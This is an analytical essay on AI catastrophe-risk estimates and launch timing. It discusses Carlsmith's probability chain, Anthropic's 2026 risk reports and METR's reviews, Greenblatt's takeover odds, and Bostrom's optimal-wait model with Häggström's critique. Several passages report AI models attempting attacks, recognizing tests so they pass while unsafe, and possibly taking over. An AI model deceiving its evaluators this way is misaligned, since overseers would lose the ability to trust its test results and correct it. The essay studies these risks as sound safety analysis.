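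The speed of AI progress is a serious problem for learning by building. Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment early in 2025. Researchers were still arguing about its cause in November 2026, by which time METR's time horizon for AI models had grown more than twentyfold. Developers had some remedies by then, but without an agreed explanation they could not know which would work on a much more capable model.

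The rate of attempted attacks by Anthropic's models fell from 60 percent to nearly zero within months, so careful development can apparently change how models behave in the situations people test. Whether it also lowers q, the chance of disaster from a successful AGI project, depends on how models behave in situations people have not tested. Järviniemi and colleagues had full access to the models' written reasoning but could not tell whether the newest models were safer or only better at recognizing a test. If a project were equally unsure about a system able to overpower its makers, it would have no good grounds for switching it on.

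## 2021–2026: Estimating one project's risk and the value of waiting

A project whose tests are inconclusive still needs to estimate the danger before deciding what to do. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made an early attempt in his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

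| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| A safe version is much harder to build than an unsafe one that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do enormous damage | 65% |
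| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. The first two steps have a joint probability of 52 percent, so his estimate of the risk given those two steps, roughly the q in p × q(c), was about 10 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

Critics object that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low a number, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about even odds at each, for an overall chance of 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his odds at the fourth should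 be better, but forecasters rarely adjust them enough. They are also reluctant to rate any step as nearly certain, and their list may leave out other routes to the same result.

Small errors in the steps can greatly change the total. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five steps raises it from 5 to 12 percent. The objection does not show that his original figure was wrong, since a disaster that really requires six things to happen is less likely than one that requires two. But anyone who multiplies probabilities this way should also estimate the overall risk directly, and worry if the two results are far apart.

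### How Anthropic rates its own models

A company has to judge particular models, usually within weeks. Anthropic publishes its judgements in periodic risk reports, the second of which came out in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the report's four risk ratings had worsened, though none was above "low". Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in the filters that cover chemical and biological weapons.

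On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that the company's models probably cannot do much harm covertly, and then that they are very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault that affects all their behaviour. Anthropic gives four grounds for the second claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad ones, the way it trained the models in question, and the results of its alignment tests. It thinks each of these makes such a fault unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Finally, the report considers monitoring and security, which Anthropic thinks are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model does have such a fault.

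Whether four moderately good reasons add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a hidden fault before anyone looks, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that each of the four findings is three times as likely if the model is sound. If the findings are independent, the odds become

1 to (4 × 3⁴) = 1 to 324

which is a probability of 0.3 percent. If a faulty model that gets past one check would get past them all, the odds are only 1 to 12, or about 8 percent. Multiplication can make a danger look too small here just as it can in Carlsmith's chain. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Either could spoil several of the four grounds at once.

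Outsiders have checked parts of this reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the stated evidence supported the rating, but they had no access to the evidence itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

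### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic also rates the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. The danger is that each model helps build the next one sooner, leaving people less time to check either. The company's safety policy therefore has a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company planned to have made its AI much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

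METR (2026) had already judged in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility that research would accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it.

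Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. The best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to be informative. Anthropic still rated the risk as low. It publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but estimated the speedup at less than a factor of 2.

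An unpublished version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

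METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disputed the claim about the threshold, saying those models might already have crossed it. They could still be safe enough to use, because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. A company that waits until it is sure it has crossed the threshold loses some of that warning.

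METR published its own measurements on the same day, after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Scores on Anthropic's index of general ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less tuned to the benchmarks than theirs.

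The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4. He argued that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a single jump in ability, and that the trend without that jump is less steep. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were only the part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic had not redacted, not the main reason for its conclusion.

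Staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, since research would go about twice as fast if AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. But the good reasons METR had in May to distrust such reports also apply here.

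### Evidence the public cannot see

The main weakness of METR's estimate is that outsiders cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

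His reason is serious, since leaked knowledge can raise the danger from every other project. Secrecy also suits a company with commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. One remedy is to let people bound to secrecy see everything. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and he wants Congress to ask for METR's full report of about 100 pages.

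On 10 November, in an amendment to its share registration, Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, so the company could say this without conceding that its August statement was wrong. At that point it said only that it was evaluating the implications.

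The same filing shows how much depends on the company's judgement of itself. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. A company with those bills would find it very expensive to conclude that its next model was too dangerous to finish. To its credit, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the line, but five days earlier METR's report had made the opposite claim hard to defend.

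Reviews also take time. METR's verdict on the mid-July models appeared 16 weeks later, by which time Anthropic had finished training two more. And a "low" rating for the mid-July models is weak evidence about the conditional risk of building AGI, because it covers only one step toward AGI and the people who made the estimate expect later steps to be riskier.

### How much difference care makes

In a 2025 post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated how much care could reduce the risk. He described what developers could do with different amounts of political support and gave a probability of AI takeover in each case.

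| Plan | Who takes the danger seriously | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, which agree on a slowdown of roughly ten years | 7% |
| B | The US government, which helps to gain one to three years | 13% |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead of some months on safety | 20% |
| D | A small group of staff at a company that is otherwise racing | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | 75% |

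The worst case is more than ten times as risky as the best. A company that moves from Plan D to Plan C cuts the risk by 25 percentage points without any government's help, and moving from C to A cuts it by another 13. If Greenblatt is right, careful development greatly reduces the risk even when nobody else cooperates, provided the careful company is ahead.

These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has seen any of the five plans carried out to the end. Greenblatt has since said that he was seriously wrong about the speed of progress. He had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, and after METR's report he came to see superintelligence within one or two years as substantially more likely. Faster progress does not change his ranking of the plans, but it leaves less time to arrange the better ones.

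### Bostrom's argument for a short wait

Greenblatt's table shows the possible benefits of a long slowdown, but Nick Bostrom, whose treacherous turn had been a leading argument for caution, calculated what would be lost by waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have an operation that could be fatal, but who is likely to die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a trustworthy superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

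Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If a successful launch lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching with a risk x of killing everybody increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

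That comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer, so Bostrom adds it. In his basic model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50 percent today and that fraction is 5 percent, the risk would be 47.5 percent after one year and about 45 percent after two.

A year's wait then has a benefit and a cost. At first it lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth

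2.5% × 1,400 = 35 years of life per person.

But each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during the year and missing a launch with a 50 percent chance of giving them 1,400 years. That is an expected loss of 17.5 years, or 16.5 after counting the year they live while waiting. Waiting is still clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, while the expected loss from dying before the launch grows. The gain and loss from waiting longer are equal when the risk reaches about 32 percent, after 8.8 years.

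| Wait | Risk at launch | People alive today who are still alive | Expected years of life per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 years | 39% | 88% | 762 |
| 8.8 years | 32% | 80% | 774 |
| 20 years | 18% | 61% | 713 |
| 30 years | 11% | 47% | 612 |

Waiting the optimal length of time gives people about a tenth more life than launching immediately. The exact date is not crucial, since even a 20-year wait is slightly better than none.

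The rate of safety progress matters more. With the same starting risk, the best choice in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is to launch immediately if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent, and wait 3.9 years if it falls by 50 percent. Waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, and a short wait is enough when it is very fast. Nobody knows which rate is realistic. In experiments over the past few years, researchers have fixed some faults within months, but they still cannot say how much this work has reduced the risk from a system more capable than its makers.

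### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety work once AGI exists, followed by diminishing returns. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it in confinement, look for faults in it and use its abilities to help them.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. The annual rate of reduction then jumps to 70 percent for about four months, drops to 25 percent for a year, and returns to 5 percent for the next five years. A starting risk of 50 percent falls to 39 percent by the time AGI arrives, 27 percent after those four months, and 20 percent a year later. In the model, that is the best time to launch, after a pause of about 16 months.

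If people could also choose how fast to develop AGI, the best policy in the model would be to build it now rather than in five years, and then take the same pause. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." AGI would launch five years earlier, but the risk at launch would be 26 percent, six percentage points higher.

Bostrom also models safety tests that give some information about how dangerous the system is. In one scenario, they delay the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they bring the launch forward by two years and raise the risk by 1.5 percentage points, because good results persuade people that they don't need to wait. Testing improves the expected outcome in every scenario, but only if the results are informative. A model that recognizes its tests could pass them even if it is unsafe, leading developers to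 launch too early.

The policy also depends on someone maintaining the pause. In the five-year scenario, a project that hurries and then fails to pause launches at a risk of 50 percent, compared with 39 percent for one that did not hurry. Rivals, investors and thieves all become a bigger problem once the system exists, so the pause comes when it is hardest to maintain. Anthropic believed it had lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos for a few months, and a full AGI would be far more valuable.

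Bostrom recognizes part of this problem. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and that systems just short of AGI might spread biological weapons or provoke a war. If the death rate doubles during the pause, some of his recommended waits shrink from 16 months to under four. But this adjustment only helps people who can choose how long to pause. It doesn't address what a project should do if it expects to lose control of that decision, in which case a slower approach to AGI may be its only chance to do safety work.

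### Whose lives count

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to counting only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. A year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, so by that standard it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by two thirds of a millionth of a percentage point. In the example above, the first year of delay reduces the risk by 2.5 percentage points.

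Bostrom openly leaves future generations for later work and warns that anyone choosing the best timeline overall would have to consider them. He also notes his 2003 finding that very long delays could be best from their point of view. Häggström thinks these caveats let Bostrom advance a reckless policy and then disown it as the mere output of a calculation. Whatever Bostrom's motives, the paper alone cannot support a decision to launch, because it leaves out most of what an existential catastrophe would destroy.

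Anyone can rerun the model with other assumptions. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year gives the right average life expectancy, but it puts too many of the deaths in the next few years, since his figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. To count future generations instead, one can use a simpler model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites. In that model, the downside of waiting is the chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. The last row below uses an illustrative chance of 0.2 percent a year.

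| What waiting costs | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of people die each year (Bostrom's assumption) | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 0.75% of people die each year | 29 years | 12% |
| A 0.2% chance each year that humanity ends some other way | 50 years | 4% |

All three rows start from a 50 percent risk that falls by 5 percent a year. The second row overstates the wait because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, so a realistic wait is between 9 and 29 years. Even under Bostrom's own assumptions, the case for a short wait is weaker than in his basic model. The averages also don't show the conflict between generations. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would do best to launch at once if the risk is below about 66 percent, while a healthy 20-year-old has strong reason to wait.

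Häggström also objects that the model sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95 percent chance of disaster. It does so when waiting would hardly make the launch safer, because it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

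Bostrom observes, without citing a survey, that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. To account for this, he makes each extra year worth less than the one before. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and life after the launch is twice as good as now, this change lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 percent. That risk is still far above what people accept from other technologies.

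The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient can refuse an operation, and one patient's choice does not commit anyone else to surgery. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. According to Häggström, Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but treats it as mostly mutual, so that it cancels out. That reasoning leaves out parents who care about grandchildren not yet born, and anyone who would give up some chance of a longer life so that humanity continues.

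### Spreading development over many years

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and he and Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI research accelerates out of control. They want an international deal that includes a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as reported in Axios' *First look*. Several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and in the open, and the most dangerous stretch would last perhaps a decade instead of a year.

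A 14-year wait is close to what Bostrom's basic model recommends. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, it would be 24 percent in 2040, and people alive today could expect about 758 years of life. That is 2 percent less than the best possible result and 8 percent more than they could expect from an immediate launch. Someone who accepts Bostrom's ethics and expects a moderate rate of safety progress therefore has little reason to oppose the proposal because of the length of the wait.

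The two plans differ more in how they would use the time. Bostrom would reach AGI quickly and pause there, since he expects the most useful safety work to begin once the system exists. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would slow down along the way, which would give people time to find and fix faults at each level of ability and governments time to adapt. If Bostrom is right about the burst of progress, some of the years spent slowing down would achieve little. If he is wrong, or if nobody can maintain the pause, his plan would create a dangerous system years earlier for no benefit.

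The group knows that its plan depends on cooperation between governments that had shown little interest in it. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the best course, even to an audience that probably would not listen. Verification would also require companies to reveal far more than they do now. Kokotajlo wants them to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders can check their work. This would expose the evidence that Anthropic withheld from METR's readers and the roadmap that McCandlish feared giving to competitors. Revealing the roadmap would be less dangerous under an enforced limit, because a rival that learned how to go faster would not be allowed to.
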